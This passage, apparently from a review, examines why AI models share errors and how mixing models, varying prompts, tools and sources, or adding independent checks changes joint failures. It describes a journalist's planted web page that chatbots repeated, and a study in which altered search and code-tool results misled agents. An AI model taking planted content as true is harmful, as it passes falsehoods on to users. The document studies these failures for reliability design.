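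Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, questioned whether the mixing was responsible. Their method, Self-MoA, replaces the different models with repeated samples from a single high-performing one. It did better than the mixed version on many popular benchmarks, especially when the mixed models varied in quality. They attribute this to a trade-off, because adding a different model brings variety but usually means adding a weaker one. They also found situations where mixing can help. In Chen's summary of their position, mixing helps only when the models are of similar quality.

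Chen tested that condition with six models whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Groups of three different models had an average ρ of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for three samples of the best model. The mixed groups were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen repeated the comparison over 60 ways of splitting the samples, and the mixed groups were more accurate each time, by 1 to 5 points.

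This is the study's best evidence for mixing developers, but it is modest. The 60 splits reuse the same questions and recorded answers, so they show that the result does not depend on one lucky split, but they are not 60 separate confirmations. With 100 to 200 questions per dataset, a gain of 2.7 points is about three to five questions. On MATH-500, where the different models had a ρ of 0.59, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting and says that another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that was not significant.

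Chen's results are compatible with those for Self-MoA. When the models were not matched for accuracy, Chen found that groups of three that voted did worse on average than their best member, as Li and colleagues would expect. The tasks also differed. Chen used questions with a single correct answer, while the earlier studies included open-ended writing, where a final model can merge parts of several answers.

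A designer can use the two correlations to estimate roughly how much accuracy to give up in exchange for less correlated errors. If a person settles every disagreement between two replicas, a mistake gets through only when both are wrong. With ρ at 0.80, two samples of a model that errs on 15% of questions are both wrong on 12.5% of them. Two different models with ρ at 0.42 could each err on as many as 22% and still be wrong together slightly less often. However, the person would have far more disagreements to settle, and less accurate models would do more harm in a vote.

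### Why models from different developers resemble each other

Eckhardt and Lee showed that failures coincide simply because some inputs are harder than others, so some of the similarity between models' failures needs no common cause in training. For the rest, the factors that have been measured are developer, base architecture, size and accuracy, which Kim and colleagues included in their regressions. Together, the features in those regressions account for between 34% and 61% of the variation in similarity between pairs of models, depending on the dataset. These are only associations. A developer chooses the training text, the tuning and much else, so a link with the developer does not identify which of those choices produced the shared errors.

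Similar errors in models from different developers are usually explained by their training on much of the same web text. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on matching customers' questions to pre-approved answers, attributes the dependence between models to large, overlapping web collections. Turkmen and colleagues also cite shared training data, but as a reason for similarity within model families. The explanation is plausible because a falsehood repeated on many websites will reach every developer that collects text from them. But neither group varied the overlap to see whether errors changed. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and compare their mistakes.

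Models may also share mistakes because one was trained on another's outputs. This could explain a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so could a shared base model, and nobody outside the companies can tell which from matching answers. None of the studies here measures how much of the general similarity between models comes from training on other models' outputs.

Developers also tune their models in similar ways, often with human ratings of answers, and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. The evidence on tuning is mostly about variety within one model. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a single model's outputs vary too little, and that the outputs of models tuned on human feedback vary even less. This doesn't show that tuning leads two developers' models to the same errors, although it might. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing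 that one model's internal representations of text can be translated into another's. They suggest that this may help explain the shared errors, but why the representations can be translated also needs explaining.

Why models share errors affects what a designer can do about it. If web text is the main cause, another general-purpose model from a new developer will probably make the same errors, while a model trained on specialised records might not. If tuning is the main cause, two differently tuned versions of one base model could be worth trying. If greater accuracy itself makes models' errors more alike, groups of newer models will be harder to diversify whatever the designer does.

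### Choosing members by measured difference

A designer can choose models that fail differently without knowing the causes. Once the candidates have answered the test questions, comparing groups requires no further calls to the models. Fifteen candidates yield 455 groups of three, which a computer can score in a moment. For 67 candidates there are about 9.7 million groups of five, so researchers often use a greedy search, which starts with one model and keeps adding whichever candidate improves the group most. With so many possible groups, the best group's score on a few hundred questions will be partly due to luck, so the designer should choose a group on one set of questions and check it on another.

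Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would simply consist of the most accurate models. Their own method is a greedy search that uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Let Y be the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, S the members already in the group, and X and E the models' answers and errors. The information that candidate j adds about the correct answer is then

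gain = I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

The equation holds if errors do not depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises agreement with the group. The third term appears to reward shared errors, but it is there because the second term penalises all agreement, including when two models are both right.

A model that errs on 10% of questions provides 0.53 bits of information when used alone, if yes and no are equally common. For an exact copy of it, the three terms are 0.53 − 1 + 0.47 = 0, so the copy adds nothing. A second model with the same accuracy would add 0.21 bits if its errors were independent of the first model's, and 0.27 bits if the two were never wrong on the same question. Without the third term, the copy would score −0.47, as if it did harm. An older selection rule that omits this term therefore tends to penalize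 agreement so heavily that it selects poor models.

This happened in the medical test. The older rule's third pick was GPT-4.1 nano, which answered only 66.8% of the questions correctly. The new method picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in that order. The first two came from the same developer, presumably because GPT-4.1 was accurate enough to include despite its similarity to GPT-5-chat.

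The five models chosen by mutual information were wrong on 16.3% of the test questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In the run for which the preprint lists the members, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9%, so adding four models chosen by accuracy didn't help, while choosing by mutual information lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point. On general-knowledge questions, the best six members were wrong on 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate and about 15% for the best single model.

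Larger groups did worse. With all 13 models, the error rate on general knowledge rose to 17.1%. The method combines answers by looking up which verdict was usually correct for each pattern of votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, many of which rarely or never occurred in the questions used to set up the method.

In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose groups of models using a score that combined the members' average accuracy with two measures of difference. One was how rarely the members got the same questions right and the same questions wrong. The other was how differently they spread their probabilities over the answer options, which requires access to those probabilities. The measures of difference had small weights, 0.13 and 0.05, compared with 1 for accuracy. For each task, the team chose three of 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,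 each from a different developer. Since every possible group mixed developers, the results indicate what careful selection can add to such mixing.

On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, three models chosen at random reached an average accuracy of 71.94%. Choosing models by accuracy alone raised this to 74.72%, and choosing them by the full score, which also counts measured difference, raised it to 75.52%. Most of the improvement over a random mixture therefore came from picking accurate models, while measured difference added 0.80 points (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16). These results used a combiner that had learned from other questions how much weight to give each model. Three samples of the best single model, combined by majority vote, also reached 71.94%, so a random mixture of developers was no better than repeated sampling, even with the more elaborate combiner.

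The gain of 0.80 points came entirely from three of the seven benchmarks, because both methods chose the same three models on the other four. On six further benchmarks the average gain was 0.31 points. Teng and colleagues also found that the strongest models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 2, resembled each other most, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, while somewhat weaker ones such as GLM-4 were less like the others. A few hundred questions were enough to make the selection fairly stable. None of the groups matched GPT-4o, which reached 79.12% on its own, so a company that could use the larger model would have gained more from it than from combining small ones.

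Both selection methods need questions with known answers, which a company may not have for its own task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to estimate likeness from ordinary text instead. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of two models compressed together. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with common patterns take less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

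(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance is near 0 for texts that share almost all their patterns and near 1 for texts that share almost none. Two models may seem alike merely because they use the same characters about equally often. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled ones.

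They then compared these corrected distances with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, after allowing for chance. Pairs with more distant writing shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them the benchmark's own interval included zero. The chance-corrected measure of shared errors was about half as high for the most distant pairs as for the closest (0.086 compared with 0.167).

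The relationship is a weak guide for choosing between two particular models. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. The relationship also depends on the correction, since the uncorrected distance had a slight association in the opposite direction. The corrected distance and similarity in meaning overlap heavily, so their effects are hard to separate. With only accuracy held constant, the correlation was −0.148.

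Tieman and Markou leave the question of whether groups chosen by this distance perform better to later work. For now, the method could help a designer shorten a long list of candidates when no answer key exists, but to make the final choice, the designer would still need some questions that a person has answered and checked.

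## Varying prompts and the form of the question

A company limited to one model by a contract or data-protection rules can still put each question to that model in several ways. Writing a new prompt takes only minutes. In most of the tests described below, however, changing the prompt reduced joint failures among replicas much less than changing the model did, because a new prompt can only remove errors that depended on the old one.

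### One question in several forms

Suppose an invoice lists 40 boxes of paper at 12.50 each, plus sales tax at the standard rate, which recently rose from 18% to 20%. The company asks its model what the total should be and offers four options: (A) 500, (B) 520, (C) 590 and (D) 600. The right answer is 600. A model that leaves out the tax will pick 500, one that adds 20 instead of 20% will pick 520, and one that learned the old rate will pick 590.

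| Change | The question after the change | Error it might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "We bought 40 boxes at 12.50, tax not included. How much do we owe?" | Misreading of a phrase in the original |
| Role or reasoning instruction | "You are an auditor. Write out each step before you choose." | A skipped step, such as the tax |
| Reordered options | The same question with 600 as (A) and 500 as (D) | A habit of picking a certain letter |
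| Translation | The same question in French | Misreading of the English text |
| Separate parts | "What do 40 boxes cost? What is the standard tax rate? What is the total?" | A slip in combining the steps |
| Opposite conclusion | "A first check accepted a total of 520. Make the best case that it is wrong." | A tendency to accept the figure given |
| Free response | The same question without options | A choice made by guessing or elimination |

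The last column gives reasoning about how each change could help, not findings. The studies below cover reasoning instructions, roles, paraphrase, translation and free response. None of them measures whether reordering options, splitting the question or arguing for the opposite conclusion makes replicas fail less alike.

A model that learned the old tax rate will probably answer 590 however the company phrases the question. Splitting the question at least makes the model write down the 18%, so a clerk can check it. Asking the model to argue for the opposite conclusion may produce some doubt, but the model still doesn't know the new rate, and it may also find fault with correct invoices.

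The gain from a second wording can be calculated the same way as the gain from a second model. Suppose the model gets 5% of invoices wrong under any wording because of the tax rate, another 5% wrong only under the first wording, and a different 5% wrong only under the second. Each wording then has a 10% error rate, so two deterministic runs with the same wording are both wrong on 10% of invoices. If each run uses a different wording, both are wrong only on the 5% that the model gets wrong under any wording, and adding more wordings can't reduce that share.

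### The same program on equivalent inputs

Data diversity means running one program on equivalent forms of an input. In their 1988 paper on the method, Ammann and Knight examined the regions of the input space in which some experimental programs failed. An equivalent input helps only if it falls outside such a region. They built the method into a "retry block", which runs the same program again on an equivalent input when a check rejects the first output. The retry block is modeled on the older recovery block, which switches to another program instead.

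In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos used the idea to detect errors by running the software on several inputs whose outputs should be the same or have a simple known relation. They treated any unexpected difference as a sign of a fault. With the invoice, the company could double the number of boxes and check that the total doubles. A model that adds 20 instead of 20% would answer 520 and then 1,020, which exposes the mistake. A model that uses the old tax rate would answer 590 and then 1,180, so the check would miss its mistake.

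It is harder to be sure that two inputs are equivalent with a language model. Doubling a quantity has an exact effect on the total, but a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a question, in which case two different answers may both be correct.

*Finding the Cracks* (2026) applies a similar check to reasoning problems. Its method favours answers that stay the same when the problem is paraphrased, whereas a plain majority vote only counts answers. This should filter out answers that depend on one particular wording. However, it would also favour a wrong answer that the model gives under every wording.

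### Repeated sampling as the baseline

Varying the prompt is worthwhile only if it works better than repeating the same prompt for the same number of calls. The standard method of repeated sampling is self-consistency, which runs one prompt several times with some randomness, has the model reason separately each time, and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known early result, in which 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

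Self-consistency can work even when most runs are wrong. If 30% of runs give the right answer and the rest scatter over ten wrong answers at 7% each, a large enough vote will pick the right one. But if 30% are right and 45% give the same wrong answer, a large vote will pick that wrong answer. Accuracy therefore rises steadily with the number of samples only on questions where the right answer is the most common one, though the guide describes this rise without that limit.

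*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines "self-consistent" errors, which repeated sampling cannot detect. The model first answers with randomness switched off. An error is self-consistent if that answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. A designer can use this procedure to find the errors that a new prompt would have to fix. Some of these errors may depend on the prompt's wording, since all 16 answers came from one prompt.

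Newer models reason at length before answering, which makes them more accurate but seems to make their remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model with and without a chain of reasoning, at two model sizes and on five benchmarks. With reasoning, the model made fewer errors, but they were more often the same wrong answer. Voting over eight samples instead of taking one appeared to help about three times as much without reasoning. But reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems on which the spread of answers mattered, so this result does not mean that reasoning made the vote worse overall.

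On some tasks, voting among repeated samples does not improve the score. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.38 on questions about video clips, while a single ordinary call scored 78.54. Two or more runs often misread a clip in the same way, such as by counting one person twice across two shots. The best of the three runs scored 80.22, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

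Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute the difference to the source of the error. A slip in reasoning tends to occur at a different point in each sample, so voting removes it. When the model lacks a fact, every sample fails in the same way. They synthesize other work and report no experiment on this point. They also concede that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

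### Three prompting styles on programming problems

The most thorough comparison of varying prompts with varying models comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve AI models write programs for 224 contest problems and checked whether the programs failed the same tests. For each problem, each model wrote five programs in each of five programming languages under each of three prompting styles, for a total of 900 programs per problem across all models. The first style was a plain instruction, the second told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.

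The researchers took the problems from a collection of 1,651, after removing those that were very easy or very hard for most models. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 tests of edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. This removed 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

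For two programs that fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence would give an average of E = FᵢFⱼ/T shared failures. The study's similarity score is

Z = (O − E)/σ,

where O is the observed number of shared failures and σ is the standard deviation to expect from chance. If two programs each fail four of ten tests, E is 1.6 and σ is 0.8. They score 3 if they fail the same four tests and 0.5 if they share two.

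The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04. With ten tests, the score is three times the ordinary correlation between the two programs' pass-or-fail marks, so this average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. Pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model (0.12 lower in correlation), but pairs from different prompting styles scored only 0.03 lower than pairs from the same style (0.01 in correlation). These correlations are across the tests of a single problem, so they are not comparable with the ρ values for whole questions in earlier sections.

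On edge cases the average score rose to 3.39, which Nogueira and colleagues interpret as stronger alignment on difficult inputs. Much of that rise comes from the larger number of tests, because the score grows with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same. The correlation rose from about 0.68 to about 0.77.

The prompts may have had so little effect because they barely changed the programs. C++ programs from the same model had an average code similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Sharing a prompting style raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, even though one style asked for something unusual. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall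 quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

The study then simulated majority votes, counting a group as correct on a problem only if, for every test, most of its members passed. It measured effectiveness as the group's gain over its average member, divided by the gain it would have had if failures were independent. For example, if the average member is right on 88% of problems, the vote is right on 90%, and independent failures would have given 93%, effectiveness is 2/5, or 0.4. Overall, effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five.

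| Members of the group | Reliability, three | Effectiveness, three | Reliability, five | Effectiveness, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

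Groups from one model gained the least from voting, yet they were the most reliable in absolute terms because the basic tests removed more programs by weak models than by strong ones. Suppose 60 of a strong model's 75 programs for a problem survive, and 20 of a weak model's. The strong model can form 34,220 groups of three and the weak one 1,140, so the average over same-model groups mostly describes the strong model. With groups of five, the ratio grows from 30 to about 350, which may be why the reliability of same-model groups rises to 0.94. The comparison therefore does not show that copies are safer than a mixture. The results do suggest that a strong model matters more than a diverse group, since the best pairing of models reached 0.97 and its stronger member, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone.

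Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, well above the share of surviving programs that passed every test (68%). This is possibly because the reliability figures leave out edge cases or weight the problems differently.

The rows on prompting also do not quite show what a company with one model would gain from varying its prompts. With twelve models in the pool, three programs that share a prompting style nearly always come from different models, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.44 measures what varied prompts add to a group that already mixes models. Varied prompts might add more to copies of one model, which have more similarity to remove, but the published averages do not report that case separately.

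The result is also limited because most of the models were small or already old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-Coder, and because the three prompts changed the style of reasoning but not the wording of the problems. Rewording could matter more for vaguer text, such as an ordinary office request, than for contest problems, whose precise specifications leave less to misread.

### Different roles for the same model

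Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested varied prompts on one model separately from mixed models. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral) in groups of 2 to 16 agents. To vary the prompt, they gave each agent a role, such as expert mathematician or careful logician. The groups either voted once or debated for four rounds, on seven benchmarks that included mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense.

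The table shows the voting results. The first column of figures is the average over the benchmarks at the best group size, and the others are for ARC, a set of school science questions. K*, the study's measure of variety, is 1 if all the agents write essentially the same text and rises towards the number of agents as their texts diverge in meaning.

| Group | Average accuracy | Accuracy on ARC | K* on ARC |
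|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
| One model, different roles | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Three models, no roles | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Three models, different roles | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

On ARC, giving agents different roles varied their texts more than mixing models did, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. A designer who chose the method that produced the more varied texts would therefore have chosen the less effective one. Agents with different roles evidently explained themselves differently but still chose the same wrong answers.

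Roles helped far more when the models were mixed, raising the average by about five points. A fuller breakdown in the same paper gives the mixed groups somewhat higher scores, but the gap at eight agents is similar, at seven points. The single-model rows average over all three models, including the weakest, so the table does not show that a mixture beats the best single model.

Yang and colleagues make that comparison on one benchmark, Formal Logic, and report that the mixture led by up to 14.28 points with eight agents. That lead comes from debate between agents with roles, where the mixture scored 53.17% and the best single model 38.89%. Two of the three single models scored lower with debate than with voting. With eight agents and roles, Qwen fell from 50.00% to 38.10% and Llama from 52.38% to 35.71%, while Mistral rose from 37.30% to 38.89%, which made it the best single model in debate.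 Under voting, the mixture led the best single model by 3.18 points with eight agents and was slightly behind with four and with 16. The scores fit a test of 126 questions, so 3.18 points would be four questions.

On this benchmark, giving agents on the same model different roles did help. With eight agents voting, roles raised Llama from 41.27% to 52.38%, more than the mixture achieved without roles (47.62%). This is the best evidence here for varying the prompt when there is only one model, but the gain may not come from variety. With two agents voting, GPT-5 mini scored 0% without roles and 35.71% with them. Blind guessing on four options would give about 25%, so the plain prompt had probably produced answers that the grader could not read. Evidently, a role prompt can improve each agent's answers by itself. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to give all the agents the same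 role.

Varying the strategy gave discouraging results in a test on competition mathematics. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a system in which one model made several attempts at each problem and the attempts voted on the answer. At an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, so the designers gave the attempts different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. They expected this to make the errors less alike, but report that they were wrong. They conclude that the accuracy of a single attempt matters much more than varying the strategies, so a strategy that weakens some attempts can easily reduce overall accuracy.

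### Paraphrases and translations

*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) compares repetition, paraphrase and translation. The model Qwen2.5-72B answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. It received each question repeatedly in English, in several English paraphrases, or in up to 17 languages, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

Translation matched or beat the other two methods only when the researchers used the best combination of languages for each group size. With randomly chosen languages, it did worse than both. A designer would need questions with known answers to find the best combination.

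The chance that at least one language gave the right answer depended much less on which languages were in the group. Translation can therefore make it less likely that every answer is wrong without improving the vote, because the correct answer may come from only one language and be outvoted. Having another model pick the best answer did not solve this, because most of the models tested as judges tended to prefer answers in widely used languages, even when those answers were wrong.

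Translation may still be the one change of wording that can reach missing knowledge. A model that learned a local fact mainly from Korean text might recall it more readily when asked in Korean. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses prompts to draw out "parametric knowledge", meaning facts stored in the model's weights, by having the model answer in several languages. The model then receives all the answers and has to choose one by majority. But if only the Korean answer is right, a majority vote will discard the fact that the translation was meant to recover.

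### Free response in place of multiple choice

The form of the answer had a much larger effect in a test by Chen, who gave models the same science questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, with and without answer options. All 18 models in the free-response test gave a usable answer to 79 of the questions. They were all wrong on 10 of those 79, a rate of 0.127 (95% interval 0.062 to 0.220). When the same 79 questions were multiple choice, the rate at which all models were wrong was about zero.

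Guessing explains a good part of this. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If 18 such models guessed independently, the chance of all of them being wrong would be 0.75 to the power of 18, or about 0.6%. Real models' guesses are not independent, because many models pick the same wrong options, but at least one will still often pick the right one. Without options, a model that guesses has almost no chance of being right.

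Eleven models answered both versions, and their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when the options were removed. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without the options and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 66% then implies that it can answer about 55% without the options, so guessing would account for roughly 11 of the 15 points lost. For the most accurate model, which fell from 91% to 77%, guessing would account for only about 3 of the 14 points. That model may have recognised some correct answers among the options, or ruled out wrong ones, on questions it could not have answered without them.

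The size of the effect is uncertain. Five AI models judged the free responses, with no model judging its own answers. By majority vote, they found 10 questions that every model got wrong. Accepting an answer if any one judge approved it lowered the count to 3 (a rate of 0.038), and requiring unanimous approval raised it to 19 (0.241). The multiple-choice rate of zero also comes from a larger pool of 52 models, which are less likely to all get the same question wrong. On the other hand, Chen had to exclude questions on which some model gave no usable answer. These were harder, so the free-response rate on the full set would probably have been higher.

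A low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the models in a group make up for each other's gaps in knowledge. Three lucky guesses among 18 models lower the rate, but they don't make the right answer stand out in a vote. A company that wants to know how often its replicas all lack the answer should test them with questions in the form they will face in use. For the invoices, that means asking for the total without offering figures to choose from.

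## Varying tools, agent software and sources

Much of what shapes an AI system's answer lies outside the model, and a designer can vary these parts separately. For example, if a model learned an old tax rate, an official table of rates would correct it, whereas rewording the prompt or using another developer's model might not. Replicas can run in different harnesses, write code in different languages, use different search engines or document stores, and do arithmetic with or without running code. The designer can also add a checker that is not a language model, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person.

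Few researchers have measured how much varying tools, agent software or sources reduces shared failures. The best evidence comes from programming, because researchers can run finished programs on a million inputs and count the failures they share.

### Another replica or another kind of check

An additional replica does the same job as the others, here reading the invoice and working out the total. A different kind of check tests for something that must be true if the answer is right. For example, a short program can look up the tax rate in the official table and recompute the total, and another can compare the bank account number with the one in the supplier register. Neither program was trained on web text, so there is little reason to expect them to fail on the invoices that models get wrong.

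In the earlier example, voting could not reduce the error rate below 5% because every model failed on the same invoices. If a check sends four fifths of those invoices to a clerk who corrects them, only 1% of all invoices still get through with these errors.

A check loses this advantage if it depends on the model for its inputs or for its idea of what is correct. If a model gives a calculator the outdated rate of 1.18, the calculator will multiply it by 500 correctly, but the amount will still be wrong. If a model misreads the task description and then writes the test suite, the tests will pass programs with the same misreading. Checks are also narrow. The program that compares account numbers will accept any total, and a proof checker only establishes that a program matches a formal statement of what it should do, and that statement may be wrong. A clerk can notice a problem that nobody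 wrote a rule for, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived, but costs far more per invoice.

### Two chatbots and one web page

Replicas from different developers can pick up the same error from a shared source. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, posted an article on his website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (Namibian Sun) that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were both repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. A user who took their agreement as confirmation would have been relying on a single false page.

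Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. It may have found other pages, or it may have given Germain's page less weight. A designer would want to know which, because switching search engines would be the remedy only if Claude had found other pages.

The problem extends beyond pranks. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of what ChatGPT cites when people ask for the best product of some kind. He says that in roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first.

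### When a tool returns a wrong answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions, and rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was still 56.4% on questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results.

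Voting would not help at these rates. If three replicas each independently adopt the wrong answer with probability 0.68, the majority adopts it 76% of the time. Stronger models were only somewhat more resistant. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% in a test with six models. The effect may have been small because further searches led to the same altered content. In real use, a false page usually competes with accurate ones, so these rates probably overstate the damage one false page can do.

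The researchers also corrupted the output of a code executor, a tool that runs programs written by the model. Muse Glimmer adopted the wrong number in 4.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 60.4%, although GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool. Mixing models could therefore provide some protection against a faulty code executor, if the designer picks models that tend to reject its wrong results. Noticing a conflict was often not enough, since two Qwen models mentioned one in their reasoning in about nine in ten of the cases where they went on to report the wrong number.

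*AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures agents on reasoning tasks, found that Qwen and Gemma models often predicted the next piece of text with more certainty after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. A replica's confidence after using a tool is therefore poor evidence that the tool worked.

As a safeguard, one replica could run without the shared tool, so that a false result from the tool cannot reach it. This would lower its accuracy on the search questions. The 14 models averaged 54.7% correct answers without searching, while six of them averaged 94.2% with unaltered search results. A second, separately compiled source would avoid that loss, provided none of its content was copied from the first.

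### Tests of different tools

In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one model as 15 agents and found that varying their tools helped. Some agents reasoned only in text, while others could run code, search the web or do both. Those with search used Google's search interface, the model's built-in search, or both. The agents then read one another's answers and tried again, usually for a few rounds, before a majority vote.

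With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this mixture beat the best competing method by up to 3.55% on average, at nearly the same cost, even though the competing methods could also run code and search. It also did better than repeated use of the single best agent, so varying the tools seems to add a benefit beyond repetition. However, the agents' prompts also differed, and agents that read each other's answers do not provide separate evidence.

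On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, at least one agent had the right answer on 65% or more of the questions, but the group's final accuracy was about 34%. Varying the tools produced more right answers than the group selected as its final answers.

Very few studies directly test whether using two search engines, or two document stores, makes replicas fail on different questions. The studies discussed here mostly evaluate designs one at a time. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions about a software project. One retrieves passages by their meaning, and the other searches for exact text and delegates much of the work to a sub-agent. Both spent more than 40% of their tool calls reading the project's files, so a misleading comment in a file could reach either. *AlphaDiana* sorts 2,857 wrong attempts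 by type of error and by harness. This shows which mistakes are common in each harness, but not whether two harnesses fail on the same question.

### The missile program written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues took a more direct measurement in programming. They gave coding agents the specification that Knight and Leveson's students had worked from in 1986, along with 15 worked examples and the code for comparing numbers. They used five harnesses and 23 models, and had each model write one program in each of three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests.

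| Harness | Models | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2 Composer models | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Code | 5 Claude models | 13 of 15 |
| OpenAI Codex | 5 GPT-5 models | 11 of 15 |
| Gemini | 5 Gemini models | 8 of 15 |
| OpenCode | 4 Qwen and 2 Gemma models | 10 of 18 |

Of the 21 rejected programs, 12 were never delivered in the required form, five crashed and four gave wrong output. Because each harness ran its own set of models, the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the harness from that of changing the model.

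The researchers ran the remaining 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Twenty-seven programs never failed, including all 11 from Codex. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. That ratio of 3.7 understates the similarity, because one poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about three quarters of the 115. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were 17 (Python) to 155 (Pascal) times as frequent as expected if the programs had failed independently.

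Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2 and the circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

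The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses. When both programs in a pair sometimes failed, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different harnesses and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same harness. The results for language were similar, with 81 of 146 pairs (55%) in different languages and 40 of 64 pairs (62%) in the same language. Changing the language cannot correct a wrong formula, because an agent can write that formula in any language.

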